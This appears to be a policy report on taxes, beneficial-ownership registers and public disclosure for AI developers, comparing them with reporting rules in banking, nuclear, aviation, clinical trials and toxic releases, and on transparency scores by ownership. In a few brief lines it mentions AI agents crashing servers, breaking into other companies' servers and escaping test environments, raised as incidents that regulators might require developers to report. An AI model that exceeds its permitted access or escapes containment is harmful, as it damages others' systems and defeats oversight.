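The deduction for share pay arises because the company records shares in its accounts at their value when it grants them, while the tax deduction generally depends on their value when employees receive them. In this example, shares worth $2 billion when granted were worth $5 billion when received, so the company can deduct another $3 billion. The employees owe income tax on the full $5 billion, often at a higher rate than the company's, so the government may not lose money overall.

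The research deduction affects when companies pay tax. From 2022 to 2024, they had to deduct the cost of US research over five years. A law passed in 2025 lets them deduct new research costs immediately and what remains of the older ones sooner. Past losses can offset at most 80% of a year's taxable profit, so the developer uses $4 billion of its $15 billion in past losses and keeps $11 billion for later years.

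It owes tax equal to 2.1% of its accounting profit. A separate 15% minimum tax applies to companies whose accounting profits average more than $1 billion over three years, but a developer with recent losses may not reach that average at first.

The example leaves out what may be the largest deduction for companies that build data centres. The 2025 law also lets them deduct the full cost of chips and other equipment in the first year, although their accounts spread it over several years. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026) reports that US corporate tax payments are falling steeply while profits soar, in large part because of AI spending. *The Companies That Got $83 Billion in Tax Breaks Last Year* (Groz, 2026) reports that companies involved in building data centres received that amount in 2025, nearly half the total for all companies. Some of these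 breaks only delay tax, since a company that deducts a chip's full cost now can't deduct it again later. But a developer that keeps buying more equipment each year can postpone the tax for a long time.

Congress intended companies to deduct research and equipment costs, so none of this proves tax avoidance, which usually means arranging a company's affairs to get a result that lawmakers did not intend. People can still object that the policy is too generous. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) argues that preferential tax rules help to fund the AI boom while the industry contributes little to public revenue. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* argues that the tax code increases financial risk by subsidising the debt that pays for data centres.

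Accounting losses are also a poor guide to tax. Anthropic's net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026 included $94.3 billion from changes in the value of its convertible notes and similar instruments, according to figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*. Companies generally can't deduct such changes from taxable profit, so any loss Anthropic had for tax purposes was probably far smaller. The tax note in its financial statements can help investors work out the difference.

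Researchers can only analyze a company's income tax if it publishes accounts. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank, found that 114 companies, including Tesla, paid no current federal income tax, and that more than 700 profitable companies paid less than half the standard rate (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tesla and 113 other companies paid no current federal income tax*). OpenAI probably owes little income tax either, given its leaked operating loss of $20.9 billion for 2025, but no public tax note confirms this.

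### Reporting tax country by country

Group accounts combine profits from many countries, which makes it hard to see whether a company reports its profits where it does its work. Country-by-country reporting separates them. Since 2016, large multinationals have had to give tax authorities a confidential report on their revenue, profit, staff and tax in each country. Newer EU and Australian rules require a public version.

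The EU directive applies to groups with revenue above €750 million in each of the last two financial years, whether listed or private. It covers such a group based outside the EU if the group has a medium-sized or large subsidiary there, or a big enough branch. For most groups, the first report covers 2025 and is due by 31 December 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Public Country-by-Country Reporting*. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its first report was due by the end of June 2026.

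Companies must give separate figures for each EU country and for places on the EU's list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions, but they can combine figures for the rest of the world. If a developer earned $1 billion in Ireland, $10 billion in the United States and $2 billion in Singapore, its report would show $1 billion for Ireland and $12 billion for the other two combined. A company can also withhold information for up to five years if publishing it would seriously harm its commercial position, except for information about places on the EU's list.

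Australia's rules cover groups with worldwide revenue of at least A$1 billion and at least A$10 million of income from Australia. They require separate figures for Australia and about 40 other places, including Singapore, Switzerland and Hong Kong but not the United States. The developer in the example would therefore have to show its Singapore profit. The first reports from groups that use the calendar year are also due at the end of 2026.

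| Developer | EU report | Australian report |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft | Yes, for the whole group | Yes, for the whole group |
| OpenAI | Probably, from 2025 | Probably, from 2025 |
| Anthropic | Probably, from 2026 | Probably, from 2026 |
| xAI | Probably, as part of SpaceX | Probably, as part of SpaceX |
| Mistral | Revenue probably too low in 2025 | Revenue probably too low in 2025 |
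| DeepSeek | Probably not; no large EU subsidiary known | Probably not |
| Zhipu, MiniMax, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines | Too small in 2025 | Too small in 2025 |

OpenAI's revenue was $13.1 billion in 2025 and, according to press reports, about $3.7 billion in 2024, both far above the EU threshold of €750 million. If it has a large enough EU subsidiary, as seems likely, it will have to publish tax figures even if its shares are not listed. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 but probably below the threshold in 2024, so its first EU report would cover 2026 and appear by the end of 2027.

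These reports will contain little information about AI. Alphabet's figures for Ireland, for example, will combine Gemini subscriptions with a much larger advertising business. Their quality may also vary. Romania applied the EU rules early, and Fair Tax Mark's *EU public Country-by-Country Reporting Directive takes early effect in Romania* found large differences in how companies followed them.

The EU has required banks to publish similar figures since 2015. The rule does not cover any leading AI developer, but it has let researchers test whether publishing such figures makes companies pay more tax.

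### Does publicity change what companies pay?

In *Financial Transparency to the Rescue* (2021), Michael Overesch and Hubertus Wolff compared multinational banks in the EU, which had to publish country-by-country reports, with banks that the rule did not affect. They found that the multinational banks' tax rates rose by a few percentage points relative to the others, with the largest increases at banks that had substantial business in tax havens.

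Another, less encouraging study of the same rule, *Does Public Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?* (Preetika Joshi and colleagues, 2020), found that banks' financial subsidiaries moved less profit to low-tax countries, but the banks' overall tax rates did not clearly change.

In 2010 the charity ActionAid found that about half of the 100 largest companies on the London stock exchange had not published the full list of subsidiaries that the law required, and pressed them to do so. *Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior* (2016), by Scott Dyreng, Jeffrey Hoopes and Jaron Wilde, compares these companies with those that had already complied. The companies under pressure then paid more tax relative to the others, by a few percentage points, and reduced their use of subsidiaries in tax havens. The two groups may have differed from the start, since a company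 with many tax haven subsidiaries has more reason to hide the list. The study also measures the combined effect of the campaign and the published information, and few AI developers have faced a campaign about tax.

Australia provides the most direct evidence on private companies. Since 2015 its tax office has published the total income, taxable income and tax payable of large companies. The income threshold was originally A$100 million for listed and foreign-owned companies and A$200 million for private Australian ones. In *Public Tax-Return Disclosure* (2018), Hoopes, Leslie Robinson and Joel Slemrod found only a small increase in tax payments among companies subject to disclosure. Some private companies seem to have kept their reported income just below the threshold to avoid publication. Share prices fell slightly when investors learned of the policy, probably because they expected tougher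 tax laws.

Public disclosure therefore seems to raise tax payments modestly at most, and mainly where a company has been moving profits to tax havens. It would probably have little effect on a developer with large past losses, because such a company has little taxable profit to move. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have far more tax at stake.

### Tax breaks for data centres

AI developers also benefit from state and local tax breaks, even in years when they make no profit. According to Fortune, many US states exempt data centres that meet a minimum size or investment from sales tax on equipment for years after construction. In a state with a 6% sales tax, the exemption saves $300 million on $5 billion of chips, and it may save more when the chips are replaced. If a developer rents the building or the chips, the owner may get the exemption and pass on some of the savings through lower rent.

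The accounting standard Statement 77 requires state and local governments that follow US public accounting rules to report how much revenue they lose to tax abatements. They must give totals for each programme, including revenue that a town or school district loses because of a deal made by the state. They don't have to name the companies that receive the abatements.

Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that tracks business subsidies, found in April 2026 that 14 states did not disclose the total cost of their data centre tax breaks, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). One is Louisiana, where Meta is building its Hyperion campus (Hoodline (2026)). Good Jobs First also found that Georgia, Texas and Virginia each give up $1 billion or more. Virginia does not disclose which companies benefit or how much each receives, according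 to The Center Square's *Virginia Data Center Deals Lack Transparency, Watchdog Says* (2025).

South Carolina used to publish the total value of its data center tax breaks but stopped with its report for the 2024 financial year. Its revenue department said that so few companies qualified that taxpayer confidentiality laws prevented it from publishing even a combined figure (Tega Cay Sun's *South Carolina Fails To Disclose Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026)). Good Jobs First disputes this. The department's concern has some basis, because if only two companies benefit, each can subtract its own saving from the total to learn the other's. But a state could solve this by requiring companies to agree to publication before they receive the exemption.

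Published estimates can also be badly wrong. According to AutoInformed, Georgia raised its forecast of the cost of its tax exemption in the 2026 financial year by 664%, to $2.5 billion, which implies an earlier forecast of about $330 million. Georgia at least publishes evaluations that residents can use to question the policy. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) summarises work by University of Georgia researchers and covers the exemption's effect on jobs and revenue and the possible strain on power and water supplies.

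Good Jobs First wants states to apply Statement 77 fully and to publish the missing figures back to 2017. It also wants yearly reports on what each local body loses, as Nevada already provides (WRHI (2026)). These figures would help a school board see how much a data centre costs it. They would be more useful if residents had them before officials approved the project, but secrecy agreements often bind officials at that stage.

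### Who owns the company?

Registers of beneficial owners are meant to name the people who ultimately own or control a company, and governments use them mainly against money laundering and tax evasion. They could also help outsiders identify who controls an unfamiliar company that buys land for a data centre or sells stakes in an AI developer.

The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many companies to report anyone who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. The reports went to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Police and some other authorities could use the database, but the public could not.

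In March 2025, before the register was fully established, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. It made the exemption permanent in a final rule that took effect on 14 August 2026. It also promised to delete what US citizens and residents had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and they can leave out American owners, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains. The Treasury presented the change as relief for millions of small businesses. The Corporate Transparency Act remains in force, so a later administration could write a stricter rule, and the law firm Butler Snow cautions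 that the exemption may not be final for US companies.

The exemption has a limited effect on the leading AI developers, because the Act had always excluded listed companies, large companies with American staff and offices, and most of their wholly owned subsidiaries. The Act would probably not have revealed that Meta was behind Laidley LLC, the company Meta used in Louisiana. It could have required some of the unauthorised vehicles that claimed to hold Anthropic shares to report their managers and anyone with a stake of 25% or more, but a vehicle with 90 equal investors would not have had to name those investors unless they controlled it. Investigators lost a way to trace small shell companies, but journalists and residents had never had access to the reports.

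Anyone can search Britain's ownership register for free. It lists people or companies that hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or control it in some other way. For DeepMind Technologies, it lists DeepMind Holdings Limited, according to the company-data site CorpSignals. To find out that Page and Brin hold most of the votes at Alphabet, a reader has to follow the chain of companies up to Alphabet and then check its US filings. That is possible because Alphabet is publicly traded. A private foreign parent might publish nothing that identifies its owners.

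EU countries opened their registers to everyone under a 2018 law, but in November 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that unlimited public access violated owners' rights to privacy and data protection. A 2024 law instead gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", and countries had until July 2026 to apply most of its access rules. Journalists and campaign groups qualify if their work is connected with preventing money laundering or related crimes, but a resident who wants to know who owns a nearby data centre may not.

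Owners have a reasonable case for some privacy, since a public register can expose wealthy people to fraud or kidnapping. That case is weaker for a company that controls a widely used AI model, and a register could name the owners without publishing their home addresses. But even a fully open register would miss many investors in a private developer. If four funds each owned 24% of it, none would reach the usual 25% threshold for disclosure, although any three of them together could outvote everyone else.

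## Industries where private companies must also report

In several industries, companies must report directly on their conduct, about which even a complete register of owners would reveal little. This duty depends on what a company does or how large it is, so a family-owned company must answer the same questions as a listed one. EU banks, for example, must publish tax figures, but US rules for banks, nuclear plants, aircraft, drug trials and chemical plants require much more reporting.

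### Banks

Most of the 4,000 or so banks in the United States are not listed on a stock exchange, yet almost all publish their finances four times a year. Every national bank, state member bank and insured nonmember bank must file a Call Report for the last day of each quarter, according to the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators. The report covers the bank's assets, debts, income and costs, including details such as overdue loans. Anyone can usually download it about six hours after the bank submits it. DeepMind's British accounts, by comparison, appear about nine months after the year ends.

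Larger banks must report more. A Federal Reserve statement on omb.report describes three versions of the form, and the longest is for banks with foreign offices or at least $100 billion in assets. No outside auditor has to check the report itself. According to the FDIC's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income*, the bank's chief financial officer signs it and two or three directors attest to it. Government examiners can then compare it with the bank's own records.

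The largest banking groups also undergo stress tests by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) sets the threshold at $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve models a hypothetical severe recession, estimates what each bank would lose in it, and publishes each bank's result by name. In the 2026 scenario, house prices fell by 30% and unemployment reached 10%. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimated total losses of more than $708 billion, but all 32 banks stayed above the minimum for capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Poor results can normally force a bank to hold more capital, though the Federal Reserve has frozen these requirements until 2027 while it revises its models.

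The banks listed in the Federal Reserve's *Background* (2026) include Barclays US and DB USA, which belong to British and German groups. Each has its own published result, even though its parent already reports for the whole group. Alphabet has no similar duty to report separately on Google DeepMind.

### Nuclear plants and aircraft

Nuclear operators and airlines must report particular events as they happen. eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires an operator to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour of declaring an emergency. The operator has four hours to report a shutdown required by the plant's safety rules, or any event affecting public health or safety about which it plans a news release. It has eight hours to report that a main safety barrier is seriously degraded. While an event continues, the operator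 must immediately pass on "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* requires a fuller written report within 60 days.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #2* explains that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) posts new notices every working morning. The NRC's online archive goes back to 1999. The same reporting rules apply to the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, which is owned by a federal corporation, and to the plants of listed electricity companies.

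The industry considers some of these notices unnecessary. In 2018 its trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned the NRC to end immediate reporting of all events short of an emergency. NRC staff later proposed a narrower change in the agency's *Proposed Rule*. It would end immediate reporting only for events that do not matter to safety, need no quick response from the agency, or appear in its other records. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC included an update of these requirements in a broad overhaul of reactor regulation. A looser rule might make little difference to the agency, because its inspectors work at every operating plant and may know about a fault before the phone call. It would matter more to residents, who may first hear of a problem through the notice.

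Aviation rules apply to whoever operates the aircraft, from an airline to the owner of a private jet. eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires the operator to tell the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately about any accident that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. The same applies to certain serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire or an airliner landing on the wrong runway, even if nobody is hurt. The operator must preserve the wreckage, flight recordings and internal documents, and file a written report within ten days of an accident.

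The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents and publishes its findings. It is separate from the regulator that certifies aircraft and pilots. It can publicly recommend changes but can't order an airline to make them. Federal law also keeps its conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, partly so that investigators can look for the cause without deciding who should pay.

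### Drug trials and toxic chemicals

Companies and universities must describe most trials of drugs and medical devices with a US connection on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, soon after the first patient enrols. The earliest stage of testing in people is exempt. Researchers state in advance what they will measure, which makes it harder to switch to a more flattering measure later. Results are due a year after the trial ends, according to the US drug regulator, the FDA.

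Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986 in response to two leaks at Union Carbide plants. In December 1984, gas from the company's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the next year a smaller leak at its plant in West Virginia injured more than 100. A site in a covered industry must report if it has the equivalent of at least ten full-time staff and makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year. The limits are lower for some uses and for the most persistent poisons. The site must estimate how much of each chemical it released into the air, water and land, and name its parent company. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each site.

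### Large private companies in Britain

Britain also requires private companies in any industry to file annual accounts at Companies House, and they usually need an outside audit unless they are small. Since 2019, companies with more than 2,000 employees, or with both turnover above £200 million and assets above £2 billion, have also had to publish a statement on how they are governed, including which governance code they follow or why they follow none. Many use the Wates Principles, a short code written for private companies.

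The government proposed this rule after the retailer BHS collapsed in 2016 with 11,000 employees and a pension shortfall of £571 million. BHS was privately owned, but its failure affected thousands of people who were not shareholders.

The rule covers British companies but not their foreign parents. OpenAI's British subsidiary, with about 110 staff, is probably too small to need a governance statement. If the United States copied the British rules, OpenAI's main company would have to publish audited accounts even if its shares were not listed on a stock exchange.

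| Duty | Trigger | Who checks | What the public sees | Penalty | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Call Reports | Being an insured US bank | Government examiners | Each bank's finances, every quarter | Fines, much larger for deliberate falsehoods | Quarterly figures on revenue, debt and computing |
| Bank stress tests | $100 billion in assets | Federal Reserve, which runs the test | Estimated losses and capital of each bank | Higher capital requirements; limits on dividends if a bank falls short | One set of outside tests for every large developer |
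| Nuclear event notices | Operating a reactor | NRC | Most notices and later written reports | Fines; possible loss of licence | A notice within hours when a model escapes its test environment |
| Aviation accident reports | Operating a civil aircraft | NTSB | Investigation findings and much of the evidence | Fines | An independent investigation, with all logs preserved |
| Clinical trial results | Running a covered trial | National Library of Medicine and FDA | The trial's plan, results and side effects | Up to $10,000 a day | Safety tests announced in advance, with every result published |
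| Toxics Release Inventory | Staff numbers and quantity of a chemical | EPA, with limited inspections | Yearly releases from each site | Fines of about $70,000 a day | Yearly counts of serious incidents for each model |
| UK accounts and governance statement | Company size | Outside auditor, mainly for the accounts | Finances and governance arrangements | Small fines for late accounts; possible prosecution of directors | The same duty for large private developers |

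### Do companies comply?

Many trial sponsors have ignored the duty to publish results. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. It found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covered. *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined, so the figure cannot show whether compliance is improving.

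Older studies suggest that clinical trial reporting has improved from a very low level. A 2015 study by Monique Anderson and colleagues found that only 13.4% of trials from 2008 to 2012 reported results within a year. The rate was 17% for industry-funded trials and 8% for trials funded by the National Institutes of Health. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), by Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, found that of 4,209 trials due to report under stricter rules, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Companies again did better than universities and other non-industry sponsors.

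Weak enforcement is a likely reason for the gaps, because a company that doesn't expect to be fined has little reason to publish a disappointing result. A sponsor one year late could owe $3.65 million, but RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* reports that the FDA's website shows no fines in the last five years. The agency issued its first public notice of noncompliance only in 2021, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance*.

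Registration may still have made published research more honest. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) covers 55 large US government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of those published before 2000, 57% showed a significant benefit, compared with 8% of later ones. Researchers began registering such trials around 2000. Heart treatment also improved over these decades, which made further gains harder to find, so registration probably explains only part of the drop. For AI developers, the lesson would be to commit to a safety test and a passing score before seeing how the model does.

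### Did publishing emissions reduce pollution?

Reported releases of the chemicals on the original US list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Some managers acted before the first national figures came out. Monsanto, a chemical company, promised in 1988 to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% within about four years.

James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that listed companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the EPA released the first figures in 1989. *Information As Regulation* (1997), by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This is some of the best evidence that publicity changed behaviour, although those companies may also have had the most pollution that was cheap to remove.

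Private companies do not seem to pollute more than listed ones, even though they may not feel the pressure of a falling share price. In *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020), Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster compared greenhouse gas emissions from listed and private US companies between 2007 and 2016. They found that independent private companies were less likely to pollute and to incur EPA penalties than similar listed ones, while companies owned by private equity firms did not differ from listed ones. They could make this comparison only because both kinds of company had to report their emissions.

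It is less certain how much of the decline in toxic releases was real, because companies may estimate their releases rather than measure them. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the companies' reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. Large reported reductions did not always match what the monitors measured. For two of the 12 chemicals studied, lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the companies' figures also suggested inaccurate reporting.

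The reporting threshold can also exaggerate declines in emissions. If a site cuts its use of a chemical from 26,000 pounds to 24,000, it can stop reporting, and its emissions appear to fall to zero. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that such effects could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Stricter pollution laws that took effect in the 1990s explain some of the remaining decline.

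A similar rule for AI incidents could have the same problem if developers counted their own, because one with poor monitoring could report fewer incidents than a more careful rival. Distinguishing a safe developer from one that failed to detect its incidents would require an outside check, like the EPA's monitors.

### Cargill and Koch

Industry reporting rules can leave a private company's overall finances undisclosed. Cargill, a family-controlled food and commodities company, is the largest private company in the United States by revenue. It announced revenue of $154 billion for its 2025 financial year but does not publish full accounts. It voluntarily announced its quarterly profits until 2020. Koch, whose businesses include oil refining, chemicals and paper, also publishes little about its group finances.

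The private companies Cargill and Koch report a great deal to regulators. Government inspectors work in Cargill's meat plants, and the company must report large positions in commodity futures to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which publishes only totals for groups of traders. Cargill and Koch factories report toxic releases to the EPA. The reports identify each factory's parent company, which has allowed researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to add up the figures and rank parent companies, including Koch, by the danger their air pollution poses.

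Koch also faced penalties despite being privately owned. In 2000 it agreed to pay a $30 million civil fine over more than 300 oil spills from its pipelines and other facilities in six states.

A resident near a Koch refinery can find out what it releases, but not whether Koch could afford to clean up a major accident. If an AI developer had to report only safety incidents, the public would be similarly uninformed about its finances. Customers who depend on its models would also want to know whether it might run out of money.

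### How well the comparison fits AI

Banks can publish a capital ratio because regulators have agreed how to calculate it. AI developers have no comparable measure of how dangerous a model is, and a compulsory score could mislead the public or encourage companies to train models specifically to score well.

Events are easier to report because regulators do not need an agreed scale of danger to require a notice when, for example, an AI agent breaks into another company's servers. A rule like the nuclear one might have required OpenAI to call a regulator within hours when its agents crashed an internal server in July, and perhaps earlier if staff had seen behaviour they did not understand. The law would still have to define the events carefully so that developers do not have to report every harmless error, just as nuclear operators do not have to report a failed part if a working backup could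 do its job.

AI developers also release products much faster than drug companies do, so a report due a year after a test could describe a model the developer has already replaced. That is a reason to avoid the clinical trial timetable. Event notices and quarterly reports could keep up better with new releases.

The strongest objection is that some disclosures could help attackers. A full account of how a model broke out of its test environment might show criminals which weakness to exploit. Banking and nuclear regulators already handle this problem by publishing some information and keeping the rest confidential. The public can read a bank's Call Report but not its examination report, which counts as confidential supervisory information under eCFR's *§ 261.2 Definitions*. Examiners also give banks confidential ratings, which the banks generally may not disclose, according to Community Banking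 Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*. The NRC publishes reports on equipment failures but withholds details of how guards protect a plant.

The banking definition of confidential supervisory information excludes papers that a bank writes for its own business and holds itself, even if the Federal Reserve has copies. An AI law could include the same exclusion, so that a developer could not make its safety tests secret by sending them to a regulator.

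Secrecy can also protect the regulator from scrutiny. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors learned of these warnings only from the Federal Reserve's review the following month. But the bank's published accounts already showed that at the end of 2022 it had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to keep, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity. Outsiders could therefore have spotted the danger that the supervisors had failed to fix, though few acted in time.

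Confidential supervision also needs a regulator with enough skilled staff and the power to require answers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can stop a reactor from operating, and bank regulators can close a bank, but AI developers generally need no licence to train a model. The Toxics Release Inventory may therefore be easier to copy, since it relies on fines and publicity rather than a licence. A similar system for AI would also be the easiest to evade, unless someone outside the company could check the reported numbers.

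## Do privately owned developers disclose less than listed ones?

Most of what AI developers publish about their models has been voluntary, so if private ownership makes them secretive, private developers should publish less than listed ones. Several research groups have scored developers in ways that allow a rough test of this.

### How the transparency index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 yes-or-no questions to score each developer on what it discloses about itself and its main foundation model, a large model on which many products can be built. Of these questions, 34 cover what went into the model, such as training data, computing and electricity; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and 36 cover how people use it and how the developer deals with misuse. A developer gets a point for each question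 it answers publicly in enough detail.

The researchers ask developers to write a report answering the questions. If an important developer does not, the researchers may search its public documents. Two researchers score each answer separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89% of the time. Developers can then correct the scores or add information, which raised the average 2025 score by almost ten points.

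The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just over 40 in 2025. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers used only what companies had already published. The next year they asked companies for reports, and the companies revealed new information on about 17 questions each, on average.

Changes in method also explain part of the fall in 2025. The researchers wrote 55 new questions and left only nine old ones unchanged. They added four developers that scored poorly. Without them, the average would have been about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

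But some developers did become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

### The 2025 scores by ownership

The table shows each developer's 2025 score and facts that might explain it. A developer has open weights if anyone can download its main model.

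| Developer | Score | Ownership in 2025 | Main customers | Open weights? | Wrote its own report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Listed | Businesses | Yes | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | Private | Businesses | No | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Private | Businesses | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | Private | Both | No | No |
| Google | 41 | Listed | Both | No | Yes |
| Amazon | 39 | Listed | Businesses | No | Yes |
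| OpenAI | 35 | Private | Both | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Private | Both | Yes | No |
| Meta | 31 | Listed | Consumers | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | Listed | Both | Yes | No |
| Mistral | 18 | Private | Both | No | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | Private | Consumers | No | No |
| xAI | 14 | Private | Both | No | No |

The five listed developers average 46.4, and the eight private ones average 37.1. Wan and colleagues make a similar comparison between established companies and start-ups, but they describe xAI as publicly traded when it was still private in 2025.

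The nine-point gap depends entirely on IBM. Without it, the listed average falls to 34.3, below the private average. Scores also vary far more within each group than between the two, from 26 to 95 among listed developers and from 14 to 72 among private ones. If someone assigned the five "listed" labels to these 13 companies at random, the averages would differ by at least nine points about half the time. Thirteen companies are too few to show whether ownership affects disclosure.

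The listed average may also be too high because the researchers left out five listed companies that declined to take part: Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Microsoft and Nvidia. They did score Anthropic, xAI and three other private developers that had not written reports, by searching those companies' public documents.

Writing a report makes a large difference to a developer's score, because the developer can use it to release information that was not public before. Four of the five listed developers wrote one, compared with three of the eight private ones. Among developers that wrote reports, the private ones scored higher on average, at 57.7 against 51.5. Alibaba, the only listed developer that did not write one, scored 26, close to the average of 24.8 for private developers without reports. The overall gap therefore mostly reflects which developers wrote reports. A stock market listing might make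 a developer more likely to write one, since listed companies already employ people to prepare public reports, but Anthropic, which was private in both years, wrote a report in 2024 and not in 2025.

### Other scorecards

Two other studies cover enough companies of both kinds to compare averages.

| Measure | Listed average | Private average |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | 46.4 (5 companies, from 26 to 95) | 37.1 (8 companies, from 14 to 72) |
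| White House commitments, 2024 | 52% (10 companies, from 13% to 77%) | 53% (6 companies, from 37% to 83%) |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 (out of 4.3) | 1.27 (4 companies, from 0.87 to 2.01) | 1.28 (5 companies, from 0.33 to 2.66) |

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their models, protect them from theft and report their limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these promises into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them by the end of 2024. OpenAI, a private company, scored highest and Apple, a listed one, scored lowest. The individual scores average slightly less than the paper's overall figure, so one may be a misprint, but correcting it would barely change the comparison.

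The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. Seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using public evidence and the companies' survey answers. They considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, before SpaceX listed its shares, so xAI counts as private here. In information sharing, the area closest to disclosure, Anthropic received a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B−. The other six received a D+ or lower. Private developers received both the highest and the lowest grades, with DeepSeek and Mistral at the bottom.

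The index also covers one developer, Zhipu (which it calls Z.ai), before and after its listing in January 2026. Zhipu's overall grade fell from D to D− between the winter and summer editions. This is weak evidence, because it covers one company over half a year and the institute added two indicators during that time. Following a developer through its listing is still a better test than comparing different companies, and later editions will allow this for Anthropic and xAI.

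Private developers also differ widely in what they promise about future risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. Both were private companies. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

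Listed companies can also say very little about AI risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900, checking whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. None of the risks were acknowledged by 32% of the 100 largest companies and an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. Of the thirteen companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, eleven mentioned discrimination, but only two mentioned that AI systems might act against human goals. The study includes no private companies, so it can't show whether they would say less. It does show that investors' scrutiny and regular reporting have not been enough to make large companies discuss the risks that experts consider most severe.

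### What else could explain the differences

How much a developer discloses seems to depend more on its customers than on its owners. In the transparency index, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses average 68, compared with about 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers. Of those four, the two that were listed average 67 and the two that were private average 69. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the legal risk, so it has reason to ask where the training data came from.

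Developers that release their model weights score 50 on average, against 35 for the others. They may have less reason to hide how a model works once they have given it away. But releasing weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all do it and score 32 or less.

The effect of size depends on what researchers measure. The six companies that scored highest on the White House commitments were OpenAI, Anthropic and four large listed companies. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Large developers can afford staff to write policies and run programmes that reward people for finding faults. Yet in the transparency index, the much smaller Writer and AI21 Labs outscored every forum member included, mainly because they revealed more about how they built their models.

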